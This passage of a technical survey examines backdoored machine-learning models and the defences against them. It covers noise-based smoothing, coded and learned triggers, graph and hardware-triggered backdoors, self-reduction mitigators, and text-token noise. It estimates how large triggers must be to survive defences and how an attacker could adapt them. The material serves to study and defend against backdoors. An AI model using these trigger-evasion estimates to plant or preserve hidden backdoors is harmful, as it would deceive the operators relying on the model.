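1. If a is small compared with σ, a sign comes through correctly with probability of about ½ + a/(σ√(2π)), which is barely better than a coin toss.
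2. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, a symbol that is correct with probability ½ + δ carries about 2δ²/ln 2 bits. Here that comes to a²/(π ln 2 · σ²).
3. All d coordinates together carry n = d·a²/(π ln 2 · σ²) bits. The trigger size is a√d, so

trigger size ≈ √(π ln 2) · σ · √n ≈ 1.5 · σ · √n.

The trigger's Euclidean size doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so each coordinate changes less on a larger input. The table gives the figures for n = 256 bits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the change per value in steps of 1/255.

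| Noise level σ | Trigger size | Change per value, 32×32 colour image | Change per value, 224×224 colour image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 2.8 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 27 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 54 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 109 | 16 |

At σ = 0.25, the trigger would be clearly visible on a small image but nearly invisible on a large one. Its size is about 24σ, far above the 3.9σ that a defender can certify with 106,000 noisy copies.

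For the 512-bit signature discussed earlier, the formula gives about 33σ, so a coded trigger can tolerate noise of about 3% of its own size, compared with less than 1% for the uncoded version.

The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly the image. A model that reads signs receives the photograph as well as the pattern, and pixel values in photographs typically vary by about a quarter of the full range. That is as much as the noise at σ = 0.25 and far more than 4 steps out of 255. If the photograph acted as a second, independent source of equally strong noise, the trigger would have to be √2 times larger, or about 8.3. The true requirement could be higher or lower. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a good reader could subtract much of the photograph. The key holder also knows the photograph when composing the trigger, and under a classic theorem known as "writing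 on dirty paper", interference known to the sender need not reduce how much information gets through.

The calculation also assumes an ideal code, leaves out the bits needed for the signed message, and ignores that a pixel near black or white can barely change in one direction. Many signature schemes need more than 256 bits, so real triggers are larger for all these reasons. Using the noisy values themselves instead of only their signs would make triggers smaller, lowering the factor from 1.5 to √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18.

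By Shannon's theorem, a trigger that must deliver a fresh n-bit signature through the noise cannot be smaller than 1.18·σ·√n, whatever code it uses. This helps the defender somewhat, because the defender sets that minimum by choosing σ.

The minimum trigger size falls sharply if the key holder does not mind customers copying the trigger. The model can then detect one fixed secret pattern by measuring how strongly the input lines up with it. A pattern of size 6σ is enough to keep both misses and false alarms near 0.1%, again ignoring the image. At σ = 0.25, that size is 1.5, or about one step out of 255 per value on a 224×224 image.

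### Who fixes the noise level last

The trainer delivers the weights first, the defender then picks the noise level σ, and the sender submits an input last. The trainer does not need to know σ when building the model, because a model that detects the trigger from signs works at any trigger strength. Once σ is known, the key holder can increase the strength of the same pattern.

Keeping σ secret helps only a little. The key holder can measure how accuracy falls with σ on a similar model, estimate the highest noise level a useful model can tolerate, and prepare for that level.

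Clean accuracy therefore limits the noise, and whether the noise disables the backdoor depends on whether anything also limits the size of the trigger. The input format sets some limits, since a pixel cannot be brighter than white and a loan application listing an age of 400 would be rejected. Someone may also inspect the inputs or check them against outside records. For example, a bank can ask for proof of income, which stops a trigger that changes the income by more than rounding. The attacker is also limited because a large change to the input can change the correct decision. If the trigger cuts the requested amount from $50,000 to $5,000, approving the loan may well be right, in which case nobody has been cheated.

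For small inputs, these limits can rule out a signature trigger. A bank might score applications by age, income and loan amount, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and add noise of σ = 0.01. Even if a sender can set all three fields freely, each can carry fewer than six bits through the noise, and together they can carry fewer than 17. Anyone could find a valid signature that short in at most about 130,000 guesses, so Snoogle would have to hide the signature in the name or address, to which nobody can add Gaussian noise.

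Photographs, at the other extreme, have 150,528 values to spread a pattern over, so the key holder needs a change of only about 8 steps out of 255 at σ = 0.5, which is still hard to see. The defender can make the trigger visible by raising σ further, but this greatly reduces accuracy.

### Learned triggers make the answers steadier

Most backdoors that researchers have tested against noise don't use cryptography. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to some of the training images and labels those images with a target class, so the network learns to associate the two. These backdoors don't meet the formal definition of undetectability, but they show how a network responds to a pattern when the mechanism is learned in training rather than designed by hand.

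Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, ran networks on 250 noisy copies of each image and measured how much the predicted classes varied, using the entropy of the votes. The entropy is zero when every copy gets the same class. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was lower around images with a working trigger than around clean images, especially at low noise. A pattern that the network had not been trained on did not have this effect. These results are the reverse of what one might expect if triggered images sat in small pockets surrounded by correctly classified images, since noise would then push them out.

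The effect was stronger for triggers that worked better. The correlation between a trigger's success and the entropy around triggered images was −0.77 across CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network ignores other features once the trigger is present, so noise in those features no longer matters.

This is a problem for a defender who relies on voting, because the noisy copies of a triggered image agree with each other more than those of a clean image do, and they agree on the attacker's class. The certified radius of Cohen and colleagues grows with the share of copies that agree, so it would tend to be larger for the wrong answer than for most right answers. The certificate is still correct, because the original clean image lies outside that radius.

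Unusual steadiness could serve as a warning sign instead. Grosse and colleagues compared the spread of entropies in a batch of suspicious images with that in a clean batch. The test scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST at telling working triggers from clean or untrained patterns, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they deliberately trained the CIFAR-10 networks in these tests to only about 60% accuracy on clean images, which probably made clean images look less steady than they would with a better network. The test also always flagged patterns they generated after training with a search method called Neural Cleanse, even on networks with no backdoor.

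An attacker who knows about the test can try to make the votes look ordinary. This would be fairly easy with a coded trigger, since the key holder can make the pattern stronger or weaker to control what share of the noisy copies decode correctly. Grosse and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Patches, with and without a denoiser

The most useful measurements of trigger success at different noise levels come from *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023), which was written to introduce SmoothInv, a method that reconstructs a trigger by searching on a smoothed version of the network. The search can work only if the real trigger still functions in the smoothed network, so Sun and Kolter checked this for four backdoored classifiers, with plain noise and with a diffusion denoiser in front of the network.

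The table covers three of them. Each cell gives the trigger's success rate followed by clean accuracy, both as percentages. The pixel triggers belong to ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes, and the square belongs to a network with two classes.

| Trigger (Euclidean size) | Denoiser | No noise | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel (1.0) | No | 80 / 68 | 90 / 30 | 88 / 2 | 82 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
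| One pixel (1.0) | Yes | 80 / 68 | 59 / 66 | 22 / 62 | 4 / 57 | 0 / 48 |
| Nine pixels (3.1) | No | 99 / 69 | 100 / 33 | 95 / 3 | 40 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Nine pixels (3.1) | Yes | 99 / 69 | 99 / 66 | 88 / 63 | 2 / 58 | 0 / 47 |
| 30×30 square (25.1) | No | 54 / 95 | 70 / 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 30×30 square (25.1) | Yes | 54 / 95 | 64 / 90 | 58 / 92 | 64 / 98 | 48 / 96 |

Plain noise reduces accuracy on clean images more than it weakens the trigger. At σ = 0.25, the nine-pixel trigger still works 95% of the time, but accuracy on clean images has dropped to 3%. Some of the other high success rates are weak evidence that the trigger survives. From σ = 0.25 on, the two-class network puts every noisy image into the target class, with or without the square, and something similar probably explains the single pixel's 97% success rate at σ = 1.0.

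With a denoiser and σ = 0.5, the nine-pixel trigger works only 2% of the time and the single-pixel trigger 4%, but clean accuracy falls by 11 or 12 points. That loss may be acceptable for an ImageNet classifier. The nine-pixel trigger is about six times σ in size, so the noise and denoiser together stop a trigger much larger than any the defender could certify against.

The large square's success rate, by contrast, stays between 48% and 64% at every noise level, about where it was without noise, because the denoiser preserves a coloured square as part of the image. The fourth classifier's trigger is even larger, a polygon of size 47.5. With the denoiser, it worked on all five available test images up to σ = 0.25 and on two of the five at σ = 1.0.

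#### A trigger made of noise

Sun and Kolter also looked for triggers that would survive their own method. They trained an ImageNet network to respond to a 10×10 patch of random Gaussian noise, which worked 100% of the time on unaltered images. With the denoiser, its success rate fell to zero even at σ = 0.12, as expected, because the patch is indistinguishable from the noise the denoiser was trained to remove. Under plain noise without a denoiser, the patch remained highly effective, although clean accuracy fell substantially.

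The coded trigger, a faint pattern of random-looking signs, also resembles noise, and the base model's decoder receives only the denoiser's output. A trusted denoiser would probably erase most of the pattern at the sizes in the earlier table. The key holder could instead write the code in broad, smooth shapes, which denoisers tend to keep, but nobody seems to have measured how large these would have to be.

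Another attempt trained the network to misclassify triggered images but to classify noisy triggered images correctly, so that a search using noise would find nothing. This weakened both triggers even without noise. The nine-pixel pattern's success rate fell from 99% to 93% without noise and from 95% to 60% at σ = 0.25. The single pixel's fell from 80% to 46% without noise. (The paper gives two figures for the original single-pixel trigger at σ = 0.25 without a denoiser, 59% and the 88% in the table, so the comparison under noise is unclear.) For the nine-pixel network, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked 89% of the time on average.

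To survive smoothing, a learned patch therefore has to work on noisy images, but that also exposes it to the search. From a single clean image, SmoothInv reconstructed patterns that worked more than 99% of the time on both of the original pixel-trigger networks. Sun and Kolter limit this claim to patches and say the method does not apply to triggers such as image warping or colour filters. It would not find a signature trigger either, because following the gradient does not help forge a signature.

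### Noise in the wrong place

Smoothing can affect only the part of the input that receives noise. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) attacked networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules or discussion threads. Their trigger is a small extra graph attached to the original by a single edge. They planted three such triggers in each network, with a different target class for each trigger, and tested them against a defense that takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input. The defense added noise to the numbers that describe each node but left the edges unchanged.

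On graphs made from MNIST digits, the triggers still worked more than 90% of the time when the noise had cut clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. On graphs made from CIFAR-10 images, they worked about 80% of the time when the noise had cut accuracy by half. These rates show that the triggers survive the noise. The three triggers lead to three different classes, so a network that simply gave every noisy graph the same class would have an average success rate of at most about a third.

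The two data sets of Reddit discussions show the problem most clearly. Their nodes have no features, so the network uses the number of edges at each node instead. Trigger success stayed near 99% at every noise level up to σ = 0.8, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Khan and colleagues describe smoothing as a certified defence, but the certificate covers only small changes to node features. This trigger adds a group of nodes, so the guarantee does not cover it. To disrupt it with noise, a defender would have to add or delete nodes and edges at random.

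A backdoor's trigger can also lie outside the input. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, built image classifiers whose output for a chosen image depends on which graphics processor runs them. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. The attacker adjusts the weights until the chosen image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then rearranges or flips a few bits of the weights until two processors classify it differently. The attack worked at least 94% of the time for almost every pair of processors, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

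The robustness bound does not help against this attack because it compares one function's outputs on two inputs. The attack runs the same input through two slightly different functions, so the answer can change even when the trigger has size zero.

Very little noise is still enough to stop the attack. Möller and colleagues added random changes measured in units in the last place, the smallest steps a computer's number format allows. The backdoor kept working up to about 1,000 units and then faded quickly. For a pixel value between ½ and 1 in the usual 32-bit format, 1,000 units is about 0.00006, less than a fiftieth of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 uses about 4,000 times as much noise. The two processors give different results only for images extremely close to the boundary, and hardly any noisy copies are that close, so the averages on the two machines should be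 almost identical.

### One backdoor, many triggers

All these experiments test only the trigger that the attacker used in training. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this underestimates the attacker. They planted four kinds of learned backdoor in image networks and measured how each trigger shifts the network's internal features on average. Then they searched for other changes to the image, of at most 32/255 per pixel value, that shift the features in the same direction and make the network predict the target class.

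The search usually succeeded, even on networks that a defender had repaired. On CIFAR-10, after a repair method called BAN, the original trigger worked 8% to 21% of the time, but the new triggers worked 74% to 87% of the time. After another method, NAD, the original worked 7% to 10% of the time and the new ones 63% to 85%.

Some of this success may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Changing every value by up to 32/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 7.0 in Euclidean distance, which is enough for a search to find adversarial examples in most ordinary networks too. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed only at the target class may find such examples instead of using the backdoor, so they steer their search along the backdoor's feature direction. This makes the backdoor a more likely cause of the success but doesn't rule out ordinary adversarial examples.

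Abad and colleagues did not test noise as a defence. Their theory assumes that a practical trigger keeps working under most small random disturbances, since it has to survive things like image compression. But their result matters for anyone who chooses the noise level σ by experiment. Suppose a defender has recovered one trigger and raises the noise until it stops working. If the same backdoor responds to many patterns, the key holder can look for another that survives the same noise and denoiser, without further access to the weights. The patterns they found are specific to each image and each network, so the key holder would have to repeat the search for every customer.

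### Noise during training

Another group of methods adds noise to the training data as well. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* treats training and prediction as one function and smooths over the training set and the test image together. The experiment used handwritten ones and sevens in pure black and white, with only 100 training images. Each training label, and each pixel in the training and test images, flipped with probability 0.1. The procedure trained 10,000 small networks on different noisy versions of the data and took their vote.

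The vote guaranteed a correct answer on 36% of the test images when an attacker could change at most two entries. Those two could be any of about 79,000 entries, made up of the training set's pixels and labels and the test image's pixels. Giving a single training image a one-pixel trigger and a false label would take both changes, leaving none for adding the trigger to the test image. The paper therefore calls the effectiveness limited, even on this easy task.

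Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, follow a similar plan with continuous noise and larger data sets. The defender makes many noisy copies of a training set that may be poisoned, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If the attacker added patterns δ₁, …, δᵣ to r training examples, the guarantee holds when

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R,

where R is the certified radius. The combined model then gives a triggered test image the same answer as it would have given had those patterns never been in the training data.

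The sum runs over all the poisoned examples, so the allowance for each one shrinks as their number grows. With 250 poisoned images, a pattern of size 0.1 in each requires R to be above 1.58. The defender also has to train many networks, which takes a lot of computation. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input using the most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues give an exact calculation that avoids this repeated training.

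These certificates address a different threat from the one Snoogle poses. They assume that an attacker has tampered with the data and that an honest party then does the training, adds the noise and combines the models. The bank would not need Snoogle if it could do all that itself, and Snoogle need not follow the procedure if it does the work. Even a proof that Snoogle used clean data would not be enough, because the backdoor for random Fourier features needs no poisoned data. With clean data, every δ is zero and the condition above holds for any positive R, but the backdoor key still works.

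## Randomized evaluation without a bound on the trigger's size

Gaussian smoothing runs the base model on inputs close to the submitted one, so a trigger much larger than σ can survive in every noisy copy. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (STOC 2025), Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at random points across the input space and use its outputs to compute the answer at the submitted input. This works for triggers of any size, but the defender must know what kind of formula the ground truth follows, for example that it is linear.

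### Recovering an answer from random queries

The idea is easiest to see when inputs are lists of whole numbers modulo a prime, so that the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose the ground truth f* is linear, meaning that f*(x + r) = f*(x) + f*(r) for all x and r. To find the answer at x, the defender does the following:

1. Draw r uniformly at random from all possible inputs.
2. Query the base model h at x + r and at r.
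3. Compute h(x + r) − h(r).
4. Repeat with new values of r and report the most common result.

If h is right at both points, step 3 gives f*(x). Because of the wrap-around, x + r is equally likely to be any input, whatever x is. Each query on its own therefore carries no information about x, and a trigger in x never reaches the model.

If h is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, each query gets a wrong answer with probability ε, so the result of step 3 is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds for every x, including inputs on which h itself is wrong. With ε = 1%, a majority vote over 15 results is wrong less than once in a billion times.

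The technique is called random self-reduction because it reduces a question about a particular input to questions about random inputs. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s to correct programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

Together, the two queries reveal x, since (x + r) − r = x. A model that stored the first query and used it when answering the second could recover the trigger, so the defender has to run every query from the same fixed state, as with smoothing.

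Polynomials need more queries. Alam and Saalmann describe the standard method, which follows a random line through x. For a polynomial of degree m, the defender draws a random direction b and queries the model at x + b, x + 2b, and so on up to x + (m + 1)b. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own. Along the line, f* is a polynomial in a single variable, so m + 1 values determine it everywhere on the line, including at x. For degree 2, the formula is

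f*(x) = 3f*(x + b) − 3f*(x + 2b) + f*(x + 3b).

If the model errs on at most 1/(3(m + 1)) of all inputs, then all m + 1 answers are correct together at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure raises the probability of a correct result. For degree m = 2, this allows an error rate of about 11%.

### What changes with real numbers

Real numbers don't wrap around. If a field runs from 0 to 1 and x is 0.9, then adding a uniform r between 0 and 1 keeps the field in range only 10% of the time. The defender has tested the model's accuracy only on ordinary inputs, so a malicious trainer can make the model return anything at points outside the range.

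Drawing r from a normal distribution does not solve this. Suppose ordinary inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and r comes from the same distribution. If x has length σ/10, the distributions of r and x + r differ by only 4% in total variation distance, so the result of step 3 is wrong with probability at most 2ε + 4%. But a typical input with 100 coordinates has length 10σ, and at that distance the two distributions hardly overlap, so x + r hides x very badly.

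Goldwasser and colleagues get around this by choosing both query points on a line through x. They assume that ordinary inputs follow a uniform distribution over a bounded convex region, which is a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With d coordinates, the procedure is:

1. Draw a point u uniformly from the region.
2. Extend the line from x through u to the edge of the region, and let t be its length.
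3. Draw a second point v on this line, at distance r from x with probability density d·r^(d−1)/t^d.

Each of the two points is then uniformly distributed over the region, whatever x is. The density in step 3 is much higher near the far end of the line because choosing v evenly along the line would put it close to x too often. For example, if x is the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions, an even choice would put v within half the radius of x 50% of the time, but that inner part contains only 2^(−100) of the ball's volume.

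Two values on the line determine a linear function's value at x. If u and v lie at distances a and b from x, the estimate is

(a·h(v) − b·h(u)) / (a − b).

When there are many coordinates, both points tend to lie near the far end of the line, only about t/d apart. Dividing by a − b therefore multiplies any error in the model's answers by roughly d. The procedure discards pairs that are too close together and takes the median of the remaining estimates, so a minority of very wrong answers can't move the result far.

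### Local and global mitigation

Goldwasser and colleagues call such a procedure a mitigator. It may query the base model and draw correctly labelled examples. A local mitigator takes one input and returns one answer, while a global mitigator returns a complete clean model. Either must use far fewer resources than training from scratch, since otherwise the defender could ignore the base model and train a new one.

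The mitigator is secure if its output is practically the same as a clean reference model for every accurate base model, including those built maliciously. The reference depends only on the true distribution of inputs and labels, and the defender should be happy to use it. Since the defender can measure the base model's accuracy, the only remaining assumption is about the form of the true relationship between inputs and labels.

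For local mitigators, "practically the same" means that the answer at every input is within some tolerance δ of the reference, except with negligible probability. The table gives the three theorems of this kind. In all three, inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region inside a ball of radius 1, and the defender chooses a number s to control the risk of failure.

| Ground truth, up to small label errors | Required accuracy of the base model | Queries per answer | Labelled examples | Error of the answer |
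| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | within δ/(20d) on 99% of inputs | up to 640s | none | at most δ |
| Linear, with symmetric random label noise | within δ/d on 90% of inputs | 2s | s | at most δ·ln(s)/s^(1/4), and zero on average |
| Polynomial of degree m | within δ/(4·(80dm²)^m) on all but 1/(20m) of inputs | s(m + 1) | none | at most δ |

"Linear" functions here may include an added constant. The proof of the first theorem bounds the risk of failure by 4e^(−s), so about 10,000 queries bring it below one in a million, regardless of the number of coordinates.

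The base model must be much more accurate here. With 3,072 coordinates and δ = 0.1, its error must be within about 0.0000016. For a polynomial of degree 2 with only ten coordinates, the error must be within 0.0000000024, which is smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use.

This drawback is partly unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the zero polynomial with (1 − ‖x‖²)^(m/2) on the unit ball. The two differ by 1 at the centre, but nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where they differ by less than d^(−m/4). A model can therefore be very accurate on average and still give almost no information about the centre.

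The first theorem also leaves a malicious trainer free to choose where the answer falls within the tolerance of ±δ. If the bank approves loans above a cut-off score, Snoogle could still tip the decision for applicants within δ of it. The second theorem's method addresses this by comparing the model's answers with true labels to estimate the bias that the model's errors would cause, then subtracting it. But the constants in the proof are so large that, at the error in the table, the proved bound on the risk of failure drops below 1% only when s exceeds about 10³⁶. The method may work with far fewer examples, but a defender would have to test whether it does.

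A simpler option is to round the answer to a randomly positioned grid. If the grid spacing is 10δ, the attacker has at most about a 10% chance of affecting the rounded answer, but rounding can add an error of up to 10δ.

Fitting a linear function from scratch takes a number of labelled examples proportional to d. If the bank scores applications on three fields and knows the score is linear, it can fit its own formula to a few dozen past loans and doesn't need Snoogle. Mitigation saves the most labelled examples when there are many coordinates, which is also when the accuracy requirement is strictest.

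### Rebuilding a whole model

The global result of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns inputs made of d signs, each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. A parity is the product of a subset of the signs. Any function of such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities. The function is Fourier τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum has absolute value at least τ. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the signs are τ-heavy for a fairly large τ.

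The mitigator works in three steps:

1. List the parities that have a weight of at least about τ/2 in the base model, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method for finding heavy parities by querying a function.
2. Throw away the base model's weights and estimate the weight of each listed parity from trusted labelled examples.
3. Return the weighted sum of these parities as the clean model.

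The theorem assumes that the base model and some τ-heavy function both have a mean squared error of at most τ²/36 on the true labels. Each weight then differs by at most τ/3 between the two. A parity in the heavy function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the base model, and any other parity has at most τ/3. So step 1 practically always produces the same list, whichever accurate model the trainer delivers, and the trainer has no other influence on the result.

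This guarantee is stronger than the local ones because the clean model's distribution is statistically almost identical to the reference. The defender uses a number of queries that grows polynomially with d, 1/τ and s, and on the order of (s + log(1/τ))/(τ²Δ) labelled examples, where Δ is the additional mean squared error the defender will accept.

For yes-or-no labels, the base model may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. With τ = ½, that is 0.17%. For decision trees of depth log₂ d, τ is 2/d, so with d = 100 signs the model may be wrong on at most one in 360,000 inputs. However, mitigation can take much less computation than learning the function from random examples. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn all functions of log₂ d signs from random examples alone.

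### Comparison with Gaussian smoothing

The defender can apply the robustness bound for smoothing without knowing the ground truth, but must know roughly how large the trigger is to choose σ. Self-reduction requires no information about the trigger, but the defender must know the family of formulas that the ground truth belongs to and the distribution of ordinary inputs, and must be able to sample from that distribution.

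Self-reduction works against triggers of any size. If the assumptions hold, it stops the coded signatures and the Fourier key that survive smoothing, because its guarantee applies to every accurate base model. It also handles the tax office's problem, because random queries rarely land in the corrupted neighbourhoods around the favoured filings.

The defender gets the right answer for the input as submitted, so an applicant who overstates their income gets the correct score for the income they claimed.

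Smoothing reduces accuracy by blurring the model's answers, and the size of the loss depends on how steep the true function is and how the model behaves on noisy inputs. Self-reduction keeps the share of bad answers almost unchanged, but a good answer is now one within δ of the truth instead of within δ/(20d). If the true function is linear except in a few unusual cases, self-reduction also returns the linear formula's answer for those cases, even if the base model had learned them correctly.

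A mitigator has to assume some structure in the true labels. If they follow no pattern, the model's answer at one input gives no information about any other input, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that a global mitigator then can't do substantially better than learning from labelled examples. In their setting, the attacker chooses the input but doesn't control the true labels, which is the reverse of the game studied by Christiano and colleagues.

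### What this means for practical networks

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that self-reduction could one day protect real models. They report no experiments on trained networks and don't claim that tasks such as image recognition have the structure their theorems require. They leave open whether self-reduction would work for broader families of functions that are common in real data, and whether a defender could do better by using the model's weights or architecture, since all their procedures only query the model.

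Photographs don't satisfy the assumption about formulas, and they don't satisfy the one about inputs either, because they are nothing like uniformly random images. In their April 2026 lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann still list how well these methods can work in practice as an open question. They also ask whether self-reduction could be combined with smoothing, and whether natural language is meaningfully self-reducible.

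### Detecting hostile inputs and neutralizing them

A mitigator answers every input without asking whether it is hostile. The alternative is to recognize hostile inputs and refuse to answer them. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when one of these is possible without the other. In their setting, unlike Snoogle's, the party that trains the model is honest and also runs the defence, so the only threat comes from the inputs. The two sides exchange three messages:

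1. The trainer learns a model f from K labelled examples and gives it to the attacker.
2. The attacker, who has fewer examples, sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender, who may draw some further examples, responds. In defence by detection, the response is a single bit that marks the batch as suspicious or not. In defence by mitigation, the defender also gives a new answer to each input.

Both kinds of defence require that f is accurate on ordinary inputs and that the defender rarely flags ordinary batches. Detection succeeds if f's answers to the attacker's batch are mostly right or the defender flags the batch. Mitigation succeeds if the new answers are mostly right or the defender flags the batch.

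For classification tasks where every input has exactly one right answer, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection is possible if and only if mitigation is. A defender with a detector can return f's answers with the detector's flag. A defender with a mitigator can compare its answers with f's and flag the batch if many of them differ. Since right answers are unique, f must be wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct mitigator.

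The same comparison is useful with self-reduction, because if the self-reduced answer at x is far from h(x), either the base model is wrong at x or x is an exception to the formula. The bank can therefore notice a triggered application when it arrives, even if no efficient inspection of the model could have found one in advance. But Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence assumes an honest trainer, and they say it is unclear whether the equivalence holds when the trainer plants backdoors.

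#### A task where only mitigation works

The comparison fails for generative tasks because two correct answers to the same input may differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Each input in this task has a level ℓ and carries a cryptographic proof that its maker knows ℓ different digital signatures. New signatures come only from labelled examples, so reaching a high level takes many examples. A valid answer has the same form as an input and a level of at least about ℓ + √ℓ. Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

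The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds f its own output. Each round raises the level from ℓ to about ℓ + √ℓ, so after roughly 2√K rounds the level is around K, where a model trained on K examples runs out of signatures. The attacker then sends an encrypted input at the level where f fails. The defender can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input, so detection fails, even if the defender may draw any number of examples polynomial in K and the attacker has only a constant number.

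A mitigator can draw about √K fresh examples, or on the order of a thousand if training took a million. Their signatures are enough to go beyond the level the attacker reached. The encryption scheme allows computation on encrypted data, so the mitigator can produce a valid encrypted answer without learning the level.

The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: strongly unforgeable signatures, encryption that allows computation on encrypted data (identity-based fully homomorphic encryption), and short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true (zk-SNARKs). Because the task is artificial, the proof shows that one of the two defences can be possible when the other is not, but not that this happens in any existing language model.

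An expanded version of the work from 2026 measures computation as well as examples. It constructs a generative task on which an attacker can defeat every model the defender fixes in advance within a given training budget. A defender who computes after seeing the input can still answer correctly, using about the square root of that budget. Classification has no such gap, because any defence that computes after the input arrives can be converted into a fixed model with a fixed rule for flagging inputs, using roughly the same total computation.

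The expanded version treats smoothing as a borderline case, because the averaging can happen either when an input arrives or inside the published model. The choice makes little difference if the trainer is honest, but the bank's trainer is not, so the bank has to do the averaging itself.

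## Noise on text inputs

Smoothing needs noise that masks small changes to the input, but text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends smoothing to models that write text about images, calls the choice of noise for text prompts an open problem.

The natural starting point is the bit-flip version of the smoothing theorem, which Goldwasser and colleagues state without proof for inputs that are equally likely to be any string of d bits. The argument is short. Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability p, where p is below ½:

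1. If two inputs differ in one bit, their noisy copies differ only in the distribution of that bit, and the total variation distance is 1 − 2p. For outputs in [−1, 1], the smoothed outputs differ by at most 2(1 − 2p). If the inputs differ in k bits, the limit is at most k times as large.
2. Flipping bits of a random string gives another random string, so the base model's average error on noisy copies equals its average error on ordinary inputs.
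3. The noise flips p·d bits on average. If the truth changes by at most L per flipped bit, smoothing adds at most L·p·d to the average error.

Noisy copies are always bit strings, so the border is not a problem here. But the guarantee is weak. Limiting the effect of a single bit to 0.4 requires p = 0.4, and smoothing may then add 0.4·L·d to the error, while the true function varies by at most L·d over all possible inputs.

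### Why tokens are harder than bits

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of many thousands. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses noise that can be applied to tokens. If each position can hold K + 1 different values, the noise keeps the current value with probability ρ and changes it to each of the K others with probability γ = (1 − ρ)/K.

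Under this noise, changing one position shifts the distribution of noisy copies by ρ − γ. With a large vocabulary, γ is nearly zero, so the shift is about ρ. To keep the shift to 0.1, the noise must replace about 90% of the tokens. *BagFlip* also applies the noise to the training data, so its certificates, like those of Weber and colleagues, don't cover a model delivered by Snoogle.

The defender could instead add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first converts its tokens into. The robustness bound then holds for distances between embeddings. But the trainer chose the embeddings and could have made them all a thousand times larger, adjusting the later weights to compensate. The model would give the same answers, and the noise would hardly affect it.

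The accuracy guarantee is even weaker, because the ground truth for language is not smooth in the number of words changed. Adding one "not" can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, so L is 2 per word on a scale from −1 to +1. If the noise alters even one word per text on average, the bound on the added error is 2, which is already the largest error possible on that scale. As with photographs, a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs implies little about its accuracy on noisy copies.

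*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that treats negation words as triggers and tries to restore the answer for the original sentence. The defended model labels "The movie is not worth watching" as positive. The paper presents this as a success because the sentence was positive before someone inserted "not", but a reader would call it a mistake. Any certificate that covers every one-word change to the original sentence also covers this insertion, so it guarantees the same label for both sentences, and that label is wrong for one of them.

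### What masking proves and what it does

The simplest noise for text is masking, which replaces each token with a blank with probability m. Suppose that x and x′ differ in k tokens. With probability m^k the blanks cover all k of them, and the two masked texts then have the same distribution. The share of copies that get any particular answer can therefore change by at most

1 − m^k.

At m = 0.9, this is 0.10 for one changed token, 0.41 for five and 0.995 for fifty.

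Even when all copies agree, a majority vote between two labels is certain to survive only if m^k is above ½. To certify a change to a single token, the defender has to hide more than half of the text. Hiding 90% certifies changes to at most six tokens. Certifying changes to fifty requires hiding 98.6%, which leaves about 14 tokens in every thousand visible.

By contrast, an exact-match trigger works only if all k of its tokens are visible, which happens with probability (1 − m)^k. At 30% masking, a fifty-token trigger survives in about one copy in 55 million. But the bound at 30% masking allows a single changed token to shift the vote by 0.70, so the defender can't prove anything about this trigger, even though it almost never works.

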